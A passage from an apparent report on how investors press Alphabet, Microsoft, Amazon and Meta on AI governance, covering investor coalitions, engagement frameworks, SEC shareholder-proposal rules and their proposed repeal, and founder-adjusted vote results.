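| Railpen | Board accountability, risk management, transparency | May vote against the responsible director if there is egregious social impact and inadequate governance |
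| San Francisco pension fund | Ethical internal rules, board oversight, disclosure | May vote against directors after material harm to shareholders |
| Vermont pension commission | Disclosure of board oversight, responsible development | May review directors' elections after a material impact on shareholders |
| Folketrygdfondet | None specific to AI | Feedback, votes against the board, letters of explanation |

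### The World Benchmarking Alliance's coalition

A company the size of Alphabet can easily ignore a letter from a single pension fund. Storebrand Asset Management's *A human-centred architecture for AI* (2024) supports working with other investors because the issues are broad, the companies are large and influential, and the Norwegian manager has often found joint efforts the most productive.

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks large companies on their social and environmental conduct, set up the main joint effort on AI. It brought together 33 investors and 12 civil society groups in September 2022, according to Bowie's *Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI 2024 Launch* (2024). The coalition began with the modest aim of getting technology companies to publish their ethical principles for AI. *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, by Makinde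 and Lee, reports that it had grown to 64 investors and 14 civil society groups by 2025. The asset managers Amundi, Fidelity International, Boston Common and Candriam lead it jointly.

Investors with $6.9 trillion in assets backed the coalition's first statement, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Investor Statement on Ethical AI*. Investors with over $8.5 trillion backed the second, in February 2024. These totals cover everything the investors manage, including bonds, property and shares in unrelated companies, so they don't measure how many votes the coalition could cast at Microsoft or Meta. Signing the statement also doesn't commit an investor to vote in any particular way.

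The signatories of the World Benchmarking Alliance's *2024 Investor statement on Ethical AI* (2024) ask companies to put four things in place and disclose them:

1. ethical principles for developing, deploying or buying AI;
2. strong governance and oversight throughout the chain of development and use;
3. the specific tools and programmes through which the company applies its principles, including in individual products;
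4. assessments of AI's impact, especially on human rights and in high-risk uses.

In a meeting with Amazon, an investor could turn the last request into a question about a particular product: "Did you assess the effect on human rights before you sold this system to police forces, and will you publish the assessment?" To answer yes, Amazon would need to have done the assessment and be willing to publish it. A set of principles wouldn't be enough.

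The statement has no deadline and mentions no penalty, though coalition members can still vote against a board individually. The coalition promised to extend its talks from 44 companies that had lacked AI principles to all 200 in the Alliance's benchmark. By 2025, 37 companies had answered its letters (fewer than one in five, if the letters went to all 200) and 26 were in active discussions, according to the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network. The network featured the coalition's work in the human rights category of its annual awards.

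### How many companies adopted AI principles

The Alliance counts how many companies in its benchmark publish AI principles. These counts are the best series of figures on whether companies did what a coalition asked.

| Date | Companies with public AI principles | Companies assessed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 benchmark | 20 or 33 (accounts differ) | 150 | 13% or 22% |
| March 2023 | 44 | 200 | 22% |
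| September 2023 | 52 | 200 | 26% |
| September 2024 | 71 | about 200 | about a third |

The number of companies that had principles at the start is uncertain. The coalition's first statement gives 20 out of 150, while PRI gives 33 for 2021. If 20 is right, the share of companies with principles rose by more than half before March 2023. If the 33 also came from a group of 150, the share didn't rise at all in that period, and the increase from 33 to 44 came from adding 50 companies to the benchmark.

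The evidence for the later increase is stronger. Between September 2023 and September 2024, 19 more companies published principles, bringing the share to about a third. This was only slightly faster than the pace of the previous six months, when eight companies did so. The coalition claims some credit. Its 2025 progress report, which Makinde and Lee quote, describes a clear increase in disclosure alongside its approaches to companies. Some companies told the coalition that it had led them to publish new information or to do so sooner.

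Those acknowledgements are better evidence than the totals, because companies faced other pressures in the same direction. ChatGPT had put AI on board agendas, customers were asking about it, and the European Union was finishing its AI Act. A fairer test would compare companies the coalition contacted with similar ones it did not. That was possible during the first phase, when it contacted only 44, but became harder once it set out to contact all 200.

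The figures are also of little use for judging the four companies in this report. The first phase covered companies that had no public AI principles, and Google and Microsoft had published theirs in 2018. The coalition's early gains therefore came from companies catching up with those two.

### Briefings, playbooks and toolkits

Other groups have written guides to help investors decide what to ask. In February 2026, the Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), a Canadian non-profit, published a briefing by Dolapo Makinde and Juana Lee. SHARE belongs to the Alliance's coalition, but the briefing is its own document and has no signatories or pooled assets behind it.

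Makinde and Lee explain why AI matters to investors, survey the rules in different countries, review recent shareholder proposals and list ten issues to raise with companies. Several are familiar, such as board oversight, risk management, international standards, human rights due diligence, public reporting and a way for people outside the company to seek a remedy. They also recommend questions that companies may find less comfortable: whether anyone audits the results of AI systems as well as the controls around them, whether outside experts on human rights and the environment take part in reviews, how the company chooses its AI suppliers, and how it lobbies on AI regulation. A question about lobbying could reveal that a company is paying lobbyists to defeat a law that would enforce its own published principles.

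Makinde and Lee say that SHARE's private talks "contributed to" changes at two companies. Open Text, a Canadian software company, added oversight of AI risk to its audit committee's charter. Lightspeed, which makes payment and sales software, made similar changes to its committee charters. This is close to what shareholders asked of Alphabet in June 2026, in a proposal that Norway's fund opposed. It suggests that the request is practical, at least for smaller companies without a founder who controls the vote.

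The World Economic Forum worked with the Canadian pension manager CPP Investments on a *Responsible AI Playbook for Investors* in 2024. Railpen describes it as a set of practical tools and a case for why investors should promote responsible AI. The investor-led International Corporate Governance Network has written an engagement guide on AI. Railpen counts it among the many texts that set out principles, and complains that far less work has gone into applying them in particular industries and organisations.

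The most elaborate attempt to do that is a toolkit with free spreadsheet templates, which CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Alphinity, a Sydney fund manager, spent about a year developing. For their report, *The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* (2024), they interviewed 28 listed companies and studied another 25 from public information. They matched Australia's eight ethical principles for AI with 12 subjects that investors already track under ESG (environmental, social and governance), from emissions and labour to data privacy and board oversight.

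An investor applies the toolkit in up to three steps. The investor first judges how much AI matters to the company by referring to 27 typical uses of AI across nine sectors, as CSIRO explains. A bank that uses AI to approve loans would need closer attention than one that uses it to sort internal email. The investor then checks ten indicators of governance, which cover the company's commitment, accountability and measurement, according to Professional Planner. The third step, for companies that warrant it, is a closer examination of specific risks. *Integrating ESG and AI* (2024), a research paper on the toolkit, adds that investors can use it to structure their meetings with companies.

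The toolkit draws on interviews with 28 companies, of which seven were financial and only six were in information technology. About 60% were Australian. It therefore suits an investor who holds banks, mining companies, retailers and software companies and needs to find out which of them have an AI problem. An investor in Alphabet doesn't need that first step, because they already know that the company has one.

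### Railpen's framework applied to Microsoft

Railpen and the consultancy Chronos Sustainability have published a framework with criteria detailed enough to apply to a company. It has eight indicators under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management and reporting. Railpen first sorts companies by how significant AI is to them. Companies where AI has medium or high significance should meet the core expectations, and those where it has high significance should also meet further ones.

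Microsoft clearly belongs in the highest group, so both sets of expectations apply to it. The table applies them to what Microsoft had made public by the end of 2025 and to the dispute over its human rights checks. Railpen's expectations have no scoring system, so the results are judgements, and another investor might be stricter.

| Indicator | What Microsoft can show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of AI | A board committee oversees responsible AI; the director Reid Hoffman has co-founded an AI company | Met |
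| Management of AI | An Office of Responsible AI, a senior council and staff training; no separate public budget for AI risk | Mostly met |
| AI policies | A public Responsible AI Standard with requirements for product teams | Met |
| Relevance to strategy | AI runs through its annual report and investment plans | Met |
| Identifying risks | Impact assessments for AI systems; investors dispute whether its checks catch harmful customers | Partly met |
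| Managing risks | Testing before release, and a programme that follows the US government's voluntary framework for AI risk | Met |
| Engaging people affected | Public notes on what its AI services can and can't do; weaker evidence of remedies for people harmed by customers | Partly met |
| Public reporting | A Responsible AI Transparency Report each year since 2024; no assurance of prompt reports on incidents | Partly met |

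Microsoft meets four of Railpen's eight indicators, mostly meets a fifth and partly meets the other three. Few companies could produce as much documentation. It does worst where Railpen asks about people outside the company or about things that have gone wrong. For instance, Railpen wants timely disclosure of AI incidents, which an annual report can't provide by itself.

Under its indicator on managing risks, Railpen wants companies in the top group either to have internal and external auditors review how they manage AI risk or to align themselves with a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Microsoft says it follows that framework, so it passes without needing an outsider to examine a model. If Railpen required both, the result would depend on what the auditors had reviewed.

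An investor could use this table to ask Microsoft how it checks the models it gets from OpenAI, since Railpen expects companies to assess their AI suppliers. The investor could also ask how soon Microsoft would tell shareholders about a serious failure, and what it changed after the last one. Railpen asks companies in the top group to document the lessons of such failures, and an answer about those changes would be harder to prepare in advance than another statement of values.

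The framework would be much less useful for telling a careful developer from a careless one. Suppose Microsoft tried to beat a competitor by cutting its testing of a new model from six weeks to one. Its committee, policy, council and annual report would all still exist, and most of the results in the table would stay the same. Railpen acknowledges a related limit. It concentrates on short- and medium-term risks because it considers AI's long-term capabilities and dangers virtually unknown, and it hopes that good governance now will prepare companies for them.

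### Whether published principles are too easy to satisfy

The obvious criticism of the coalition's early campaign is that publishing principles takes a company almost no effort. A communications team can write a page on fairness and accountability in a week, without any engineer having to read it. Principles are also easy to change. In February 2025 Google removed a pledge not to pursue AI for weapons, but it still had principles, so a count like the Alliance's would not have shown the change.

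Evidence from outside the coalition supports the criticism. Railpen finds that technology companies increasingly publish principles, but very few companies of any kind disclose the policies, risks or management processes behind them. Sodali found that about 60% of the 30 largest companies on the London market reported having an AI policy, but few gave enough detail for an investor to judge it. Only 13 mentioned training the board in AI, and four discussed whether their directors had relevant skills. Makinde and Lee cite research by Öykü Işık and Ankita Goswami, of the Swiss business school IMD, who found that companies struggle to turn principles into lasting practice because responsibility is unclear, resources are short and the work isn't part of their strategy.

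The coalition's 2024 statement calls the publication of principles "a minimum standard of disclosure" and says that companies must go further. Before it came out, ESG Investor's *WBA Sharpens Ethical AI Focus* reported that the World Benchmarking Alliance would demand more on human rights impact assessments and governance. When the statement was released, the Alliance's *WBA, investors and civil society call on tech companies* (2024) warned that weak controls could cost companies money and expose society to "tremendous risks".

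There is also a reasonable case for starting with the easy step of asking companies to publish principles. Investors, employees and journalists can then cite those principles if a company breaks them. In September 2023, three quarters of the companies in the benchmark had not published any, so the request did separate some companies from others.

But the case depends on the second stage, where the results are weaker. The adoption figures count principles, the easiest of the four things the coalition now asks for. Railpen, summarising the coalition's findings from its work with 28 companies, reports that the other three, governance, impact assessments and checks on the buying and selling of AI, all remained unclear. The rise from 52 companies to 71 is therefore good evidence that more companies will describe their values when investors ask, but very weak evidence that they test their products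 differently.

Some investors have responded by relying less on documents. Fidelity International, one of the coalition's leaders, questioned 31 Australian-listed companies about AI because it considered their disclosures incomplete, according to Hargreaves Lansdown. It asked about strategy, the board's abilities, risk management, ethical safeguards and the workforce, then used the answers to compare the companies. Directors find it harder to bluff in a conversation than in a report, especially if the investor has already heard thirty other boards answer the same question. However, the public and most other shareholders never hear the answers.

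## How a shareholder proposal reaches the ballot

The rule now numbered 14a-8 dates from 1942. It requires a company to print any qualifying shareholder proposal, so filers don't have to pay to reach other shareholders. The rule was still in force in early December 2026, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which wrote it, has stopped ruling on disputes about it and has proposed to abolish it.

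### From filing to the meeting

To file a proposal, an investor must have held $2,000 of the company's shares for at least three years, $15,000 for two years, or $25,000 for one. At mid-2025 prices, someone who had owned five Microsoft shares for three years would have qualified. Investors can't pool shares to reach a threshold. They must keep their shares until the meeting and offer the company times to discuss the proposal.

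Each person may submit one proposal per meeting, and the proposal and its supporting statement together may not exceed 500 words. A filer worried about AI-designed pathogens would have about one printed page to explain the danger, argue that the company's controls fall short, and state a request.

The proposal must reach the company at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement, which tells shareholders what they will vote on. Microsoft released its 2025 proxy statement on 21 October, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft in Rare Move Skips SEC Input to Bar Investor Plan* (2025), so filers for the meeting of 8 December 2026 had until about 23 June. Shareholders will therefore vote on requests written more than five months earlier. An investor who learned of a serious AI accident in August would have to wait until the 2027 meeting to bring a proposal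 about it to a vote.

The company then checks whether the filer qualifies. It has 14 days to point out a fixable defect, such as missing proof of ownership, and the filer has 14 days to reply. If the proposal is in order, the company can include it in the proxy statement, negotiate its withdrawal with the filer, or try to exclude it. Filers often withdraw in return for a concession, and a firm promise can be worth more to them than an advisory vote.

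If the company prints the proposal, the board usually adds a statement opposing it. This statement has no word limit, though the company must show it to the filer at least 30 days before filing the final proxy statement.

The filer cannot reply in the proxy statement but can publish an appeal to other shareholders. Anyone who owns more than $5 million of the company's shares must send written appeals to the SEC, which posts them online as a "notice of exempt solicitation". Investor Advocates for Social Justice filed one on 26 October for the human rights proposal at Microsoft because its co-filers were above that threshold. Their combined holding is almost four times the $80 million held by the filers of the same request in 2025. Smaller holders have also filed these notices. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that files proposals on AI training data, stated in its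 *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* at Microsoft that it owned less than $5 million of stock and was filing voluntarily.

Last, the filer or a representative must present the proposal at the meeting. If neither does, and they have no good reason, the company can refuse that filer's proposals for the next two calendar years.

### The grounds for leaving a proposal out

Rule 14a-8 lists 13 substantive grounds on which a company may omit a proposal. Six of them matter most for AI.

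| Ground | What the company may leave out | A possible case in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | Requests about day-to-day management, or that micromanage the company | A request to use one method of training models instead of another |
| Substantially implemented | Requests the company has already largely met | A request for an AI risk report at a company that publishes one |
| Economic relevance | Requests about operations that make up less than 5% of assets, earnings and sales and aren't otherwise significant to the company | A request about a minor AI research project |
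| Duplication | Requests that largely repeat one already received for the same meeting | Two requests for reports on AI misinformation |
| Resubmission | Requests on a subject that won too few votes in recent years | A third request about training data |
| Improper under state law | Demands that shareholders have no legal power to make | An order to stop training a model |

The last ground explains why almost every proposal "requests" something. State law generally leaves the running of a company to its board, so a company could use this ground to exclude an order from shareholders but not a request.

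Ordinary business is the ground for exclusion that most threatens AI proposals. It lets a company exclude a proposal about routine matters that shareholders can't practically supervise, such as which software to buy. The SEC makes an exception for proposals that focus on a significant social policy issue, but a company can still exclude these if they micromanage it by going too deeply into complex details or dictating a specific method or timetable.

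In the winter of 2023–24, Apple and Disney tried to keep two AI proposals off their ballots. The proposals came from the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, and asked each company to report on its use of AI and disclose any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Both companies asked SEC staff for a no-action letter, in which the staff say they won't object if a company leaves a proposal out. They argued that their choice of technology was ordinary business. The staff refused in January 2024, finding that the proposals went beyond ordinary business and didn't micromanage the companies. Apple had to hold its vote, and more than a third of the votes cast were in favour.

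The rulings made it much harder for a company to argue that AI is merely a choice of software. But they protected only a mild request, which Apple could have met by describing what it was already doing. Staff letters are also informal opinions that bind neither the courts nor later staff, and the guidance behind these two has changed. In February 2025 the staff withdrew guidance that had favoured shareholders (Zepralka, Perry and Walsh, *The 2026 Proxy Season*, 2026). Under its replacement, Staff Legal Bulletin 14M, an issue has to be significant to the company in question rather than to society at large. This could hurt an AI proposal at a restaurant chain, but Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would struggle to argue that AI is insignificant to their businesses.

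The bar on micromanagement is the harder test for a proposal meant to change how a company develops AI. Norway's fund applies a similar test when it votes, but under Rule 14a-8 a proposal that fails may never reach the ballot. A request that Alphabet report on how its board oversees the risk of a model helping someone make a biological weapon would probably pass. A request to run six named tests on every new model, and to withhold any model that fails one, would do more to prevent an accident but is nearly a textbook case of micromanagement. Filers therefore have good reason to ask for reports, which companies can often provide without changing a product.

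### The votes a proposal needs in order to return

A company may leave a proposal off the ballot if an earlier vote on substantially the same subject drew too little support. Shareholders must have voted on the subject in the past five calendar years, most recently in the past three, and support in the latest vote must have been below 5% if they had voted on it once, 15% if twice, or 25% if three or more times.

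These percentages include the founders' votes, so they are much harder to reach at Alphabet and Meta than at a company with one vote per share. Founders held 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta at the time of the 2026 meetings, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Glass Lewis is a proxy adviser, a firm that recommends to investors how to vote. If the founders oppose a proposal and every share votes, the filer needs the following support from everyone else:

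| Votes in the past five years | Official threshold | Support needed from other votes at Alphabet | Support needed from other votes at Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 11% | 13% |
| Two | 15% | 32% | 38% |
| Three or more | 25% | 53% | 64% |

By the third vote, a proposal at either company needs a majority of the votes held by outside shareholders just to be eligible for resubmission. If some of those shareholders don't vote, it needs a larger share of the votes the others cast.

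Three AI proposals fell short of the resubmission thresholds in 2026. A proposal to add AI oversight to the charter of Alphabet's audit committee won 3.7%, which is below the lowest threshold, so Alphabet can exclude it regardless of how many times shareholders have voted on it. The other two asked Alphabet and Meta to report on the data used to train AI. Support went from 12.4% in 2025 to 12.3% in 2026 at Alphabet, and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta. The threshold after two votes is 15%, and any earlier vote on the subject would only raise it to 25%. The companies can therefore omit all three proposals from their 2027, 2028 and 2029 ballots. The proposals could return in 2030, when the 2026 votes will be more than three calendar years old.

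A request that Amazon report on how AI and data centres affect its climate targets did better. It won 20.1% of the vote in 2025 and 18.4% in 2026, which is enough for it to be resubmitted after two votes. If shareholders vote on it again in 2027, it will need 25% to remain eligible for resubmission.

A company may include a proposal even when it has the right to exclude it. Glass Lewis counted one exclusion notice from Alphabet in each of the past two years, and two from Meta in 2025 and none in 2026. Both companies may prefer to let a weak proposal go to a vote and lose again, since their founders can defeat it and excluding it might provoke a lawsuit.

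The bar applies to any proposal on the same subject, no matter who files it, so a poorly drafted proposal can block a better one from another investor for three years. The more broadly a company defines the subject, the more proposals it can try to exclude. Alphabet might argue that 3.7% support for one change to its audit committee's charter rules out any proposal on how its board oversees AI, including one about extreme risks. The filer would answer that those are different subjects. Until recently, SEC staff would have given an opinion on which side was right.

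### The end of SEC rulings

A company that wants to exclude a proposal must send its reasons to the SEC and the filer, normally at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement. For decades most companies then waited for a no-action letter from the SEC. The letter did not settle the law, but it made a lawsuit much less likely to succeed. If the SEC refused to issue one, the company usually printed the proposal.

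Microsoft broke with that custom in October 2025, when a government shutdown had closed most of the SEC. The company had asked for a no-action letter in August to leave out a proposal for an independent board chair, because it believed that John Chevedden, a frequent filer, had submitted it late. It then excluded the proposal without receiving the letter. BCLP, a law firm, reports that Chevedden responded with a published appeal to shareholders to vote against the chair of the board's governance committee.

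On 17 November 2025, the SEC staff announced that they would stop giving views on almost all exclusions of shareholder proposals for the season running to September 2026, because the government shutdown had left them short of time and companies already had plenty of published guidance. They would still give views on excluding proposals that might be improper under state law. For other exclusions, a company that declared it had a reasonable basis could get a letter of "no objection", but the staff relied on the company's word and did not examine the proposal. Zepralka and colleagues counted about 191 exclusion notices in 2026, of which 158 received such a letter.

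On 14 August 2026 the SEC staff stopped reviewing companies' plans to exclude shareholder proposals entirely. They will no longer consider the state law question or send "no objection" letters, according to Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026). Companies must still file a notice with their reasons for excluding a proposal, according to Fenwick, another law firm. A shareholder who disagrees can appeal to other shareholders or go to court, but a lawsuit can easily cost more than the shares that qualified them to file the proposal are worth.

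Amazon's ballot changed most visibly. In 2025 the company sent twelve exclusion notices. SEC staff agreed with five, filers withdrew three proposals, and the remaining four went to a vote. In 2026 it sent seven notices, and none of those proposals went to a vote. Glass Lewis thinks the lack of SEC review had a significant impact. The contrast supports that view, but it covers only one company over two years, and the 2026 proposals may have been weaker. Glass Lewis doesn't list what the seven proposals asked for, so its count doesn't show whether Amazon kept an AI safety proposal off the ballot. Amazon's shareholders did vote on the climate request, so the company didn't exclude AI altogether.

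Amazon does not appear typical. Zepralka and colleagues found no material rise in the rate of exclusions across the market and suggest that fear of litigation restrained companies. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins noted that filers had brought only six lawsuits over exclusions and called the SEC staff's role as go-between unnecessary.

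The small number of lawsuits is weak evidence that the exclusions were fair, because few filers can afford to sue. In its *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026), the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large pension funds, defended the staff as a fair arbiter and argued that companies also benefited from the review. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* predicts that filers may challenge exclusions more aggressively in 2027.

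Investors also filed fewer proposals across the market, with submissions falling 17%, from 951 in 2025 to about 789 in 2026. The SEC's withdrawal may have discouraged some filers, but it can't explain the whole decline. Environmental proposals, for example, had already dropped from 182 in 2024 to 138 in 2025, before the staff withdrew, and then fell to 97 in 2026. AI proposals rose from 12 in 2024 to 18 in 2025 and 20 in 2026, and companies have put about 90% of them to a vote. Through the 2026 season, the changes at the SEC had not generally kept AI proposals off ballots.

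### The proposal to abolish the rule

When Atkins called for changes in October 2025, the SEC was expected to "modernize" Rule 14a-8, according to ESG Dive. On 16 September 2026, the SEC instead proposed to abolish the rule. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would leave the role of shareholder proposals to state law and companies' governing documents.

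A second change in the SEC's plan would make it harder for shareholders to pass a proposal that the company refuses to print. Most shareholders vote by returning a proxy card, which authorises management to cast their votes at the meeting. Someone at the meeting may raise a proposal that isn't on the card, and current rules sometimes stop management from using absent shareholders' votes against it. The plan would let management use those votes in more cases, unless the shareholder had ticked a box to forbid it. Shareholders who didn't notice the box could have their votes cast against an AI proposal they had never seen.

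The public comment period closed on 20 November, and the SEC could hold its final vote before the 2027 annual meeting season, according to *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026). James McRitchie, a long-standing shareholder activist, wrote these talking points for investors who want Congress to intervene. Opponents could also challenge a final decision in court.

The SEC now argues that the rule should be abolished because Congress never gave the agency the power to make companies carry these proposals. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC regulate how people seek shareholders' votes, but the agency thinks the rule goes beyond that. The main difficulty with this argument is that the SEC enforced the rule for more than 80 years, and in 1947 a federal appeals court upheld its use of an early version against Transamerica.

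The policy case for rescinding Rule 14a-8 is that the rule costs companies money, draws the SEC into judging state law, and has stopped states and companies from working out their own arrangements. The SEC makes the last two points in its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026). Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, has also argued that filers should have a meaningful economic stake in the company, which five shares do not provide.

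The costs are small for the companies that receive most AI proposals. The SEC estimates that abolition would save $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal. Shareholders of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta voted on more than 175 proposals in the past five years, which at $49,000 each comes to under $10 million for three of the most profitable companies in the world. Cost is a stronger objection for a small company that repeatedly receives proposals from the same filer.

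McRitchie objects that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. He cites research by Vicente Cuñat, Mireia Giné and Maria Guadalupe, who found that passing a governance proposal was associated with a 1.3% rise in the share price beyond what would be expected from the market. The finding supports keeping the rule for governance proposals but is weak evidence for keeping it for AI proposals, because it concerns proposals that pass, and none of the AI proposals in Zepralka and colleagues' count had won a majority.

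The better argument for AI proposals is that boards can learn from them what worries shareholders before it leads to a loss. IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee* (2026) makes this point about subjects such as AI, where investors are still working out what they expect of boards. A shareholder can raise the same concern in a private letter, but the board won't learn from it how many other shareholders agree. Large index managers have also become more cautious in private talks since February 2025, when the SEC suggested that pressing management too hard could subject them to stricter disclosure rules.

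Without the rule, a filer's rights would depend on where a company is incorporated. Texas, for example, lets certain listed companies limit proposals to investors who hold at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares, and who solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. In 2026, ten companies asked their shareholders to approve moving their incorporation from Delaware to Texas, up from none the year before, according to Cooley.

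Some filers are asking companies to promise ballot access whatever the SEC decides. *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026) reports that the National Legal and Policy Center filed such proposals at Procter & Gamble, Microsoft and Oracle, and that Microsoft settled with the group by agreeing to preserve proposal rights through 2027. The rule's defenders therefore include conservative campaigners as well as the Catholic sisters pressing Microsoft on human rights. The agreement should let both groups file for Microsoft's annual meeting after this one, but it doesn't bind Alphabet, Amazon or Meta.

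Alphabet published its last proxy statement on 24 April, so shareholders must submit proposals for its 2027 meeting by about 25 December 2026. McRitchie wants the SEC to apply the current rule to proposals submitted before any change. Unless the SEC agrees, shareholders could meet the deadline and still find in the spring that Alphabet no longer has to include their proposals in its proxy statement.

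## How the votes are counted and what a percentage means

In 2026, a proposal about AI and climate commitments won 6.9% of the vote at Meta, and an almost identical one won 18.4% at Amazon. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and outside investors there probably supported the proposal at least as much as those at Amazon did. Results at the four companies are comparable only after excluding the founders' votes.

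### Removing the founders' votes

Analysts normally calculate support for a proposal by dividing the votes for it by the total votes for and against. Some also count abstentions in the total, but this makes little difference. The counts in Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2024) give 19.1% support for a proposal requesting a report on how customers use certain technologies, or 18.9% with abstentions.

If the founders vote against a proposal, support among everyone else is:

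outside support = reported support ÷ (1 − founders' share of the votes cast)

The founders hold 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet. If every share had voted and the founders had voted against the climate proposal, its 7.4% support would equal about 16% of outside votes (7.4 ÷ 0.471). On the same assumptions, with the founders holding 60.8% of the votes at Meta, 6.9% support there would equal about 18% of outside votes (6.9 ÷ 0.392).

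But some outside shareholders don't vote, so the founders' share of the votes cast is larger than their share of all eligible votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, puts turnout at 91.3%. The founders' 52.9% of eligible votes therefore becomes about 58% of the votes cast (52.9 / 0.913), which raises the estimate of outside support to about 17.5%.

Even that turnout figure is too high for this purpose because it includes broker non-votes. These are shares held through brokers whose customers sent no instructions. They count as present because a broker may vote them on routine matters such as the choice of auditor, but the broker may not vote them on a shareholder proposal. Without them, only 87% of Alphabet's votes were cast on the climate proposal. The founders accounted for about 61% of the votes for and against, and outside support came to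 almost 19%.

The corrections are larger at Meta. Zuckerberg had 3.42 billion votes, equal to about 69% of the for and against votes reported in Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026). Excluding his votes, support among outside shareholders was 22.3%, according to Mr. CorpGov's *Meta AGM Results* (2026).

| Support for the 2026 climate and AI proposal | Alphabet | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 7.4% | 6.9% | 18.4% |
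| Without founders, if every share had voted | 16% | 18% | – |
| Corrected for turnout | 17.5% | 20% | – |
| Corrected for broker non-votes as well | 19% | 22% | – |

These estimates assume that Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, voted against the proposal, and the vote counts strongly support this. The founders held about 7.5 billion votes, but only 907 million votes were cast in favour. Abstentions, broker non-votes and absent shares add less than 1.9 billion, so most of the founders' votes must have gone against the proposal.

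It is less clear who counts as an outsider. Other Alphabet insiders also own shares with ten votes each, and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates support at 22.6% excluding all such shares. Jeff Bezos is also an insider at Amazon. If he cast a tenth of the votes and opposed the proposal, support among the rest would be 20.4%. The safest reading is that roughly a fifth of outside votes backed the climate proposal at each company.

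Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its results don't need this correction. Its human rights proposal won 26% of the vote in 2025. The same level of support among outside shareholders would have produced a total of about 10% at Alphabet or 8% at Meta, based on those companies' 2026 turnout.

The AI proposals, however, would have failed even without the founders' votes. The most popular AI request of 2026 among other shareholders, for a report on training data, won about 31% of outside votes at Alphabet and 33% at Meta. By contrast, the founders did defeat a proposal to give every voting share at Alphabet one vote, which won about 79% of outside votes but only 31% overall.

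### Average support since 2024

According to Glass Lewis, average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta was 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. These averages include the founders' votes. The average fell by almost two thirds in two years, but the real decline in support was probably smaller.

Glass Lewis's average for 2024 is hard to reproduce. The counts in Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024) give 7.4% for a proposal on board oversight of AI, 17.6% for one on misinformation and 18.6% for one on AI-driven advertising. At Amazon, a proposed board committee on AI won 9.7%, and the request about customers' use of technology won 19.1%. These five average 14.5%. *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals* (Cavé, Hearon and O'Brien, 2024) reports that only three AI proposals at US companies won more than 20% in the first half of 2024, at Apple, Netflix and Warner Bros.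 Glass Lewis includes proposals indirectly related to AI, so its average may contain some more popular requests that other analysts leave out.

The 2026 average is low partly because of one unusual vote. A proposal for a council of workers to advise Amazon on AI won 0.001%. Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) lists five shareholder proposals presented at the meeting, but the printed ballot had only four, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Amazon Com Inc* (2026), and the workers' council wasn't among them. Most shareholders vote in advance, so they couldn't support it. Glass Lewis treats the result as a sign that investors are reluctant to override boards, but such a vote can't show that. Without this vote, the average is about 8.5%. Also leaving out a request about water use at Alphabet, which won 1.5%, brings the average to 9.3%, close to the 2025 figure.

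Requests that shareholders voted on more than once are a better guide. The table shows those at Alphabet, with a dash where the request wasn't on the ballot. The 2025 result on advertising comes from PRI.

| Request at Alphabet | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | 18.6% | 14.3% | – |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 17.6% | – | 9.3% |
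| AI oversight by the audit committee | 7.4% | – | 3.7% |
| Report on data used for AI | – | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| Report on climate goals and AI's energy demand | – | 8.2% | 7.4% |

The requests from 2024 lost between a quarter and a half of their support, while support for those from 2025 barely changed. Support for the training data request was steady at Meta too. The trend for Amazon's climate proposal depends on which count is used for 2025. Glass Lewis gives 20.1%, but *amazon 2025 shareholder proposals* (2025), from ICCR, a coalition of faith-based investors, gives 23.2%. Counting broker non-votes differently could produce a gap of about that size.

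### Why support fell

The best explanation for the fall in support after 2024 is that investors turned against social and environmental proposals in general. *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (Stewart, 2026) reports that average support for these proposals at large and medium-sized US companies fell from 18.8% in 2023 to 15.2% in 2024 and 11.6% in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, both this average and support for Alphabet's advertising proposal fell by about a quarter. In the wider count in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026), average support levelled off in 2026, at 10%, and support for most of the repeated AI requests also levelled off that year.

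Political pressure and the SEC's February 2025 guidance on how hard large managers may press companies probably contributed to the decline in support. But Westcott describes the decline as already four years old, so it began well before the guidance. Mishra found that support for AI proposals, except those about the environment, had fallen less than support for social and environmental proposals generally.

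The effect of better company disclosure on support is harder to test. It may have lowered support for the proposal on Alphabet's audit committee, which won half as much support in 2026 as in 2024. Alphabet created a separate board committee on risk and compliance in October 2025 and cited it when opposing the proposal. But Alphabet also argued that its existing rules covered training data, and support for the proposal on training data stayed flat. If better disclosure were the main cause of lower support, support for repeated proposals would probably have kept falling.

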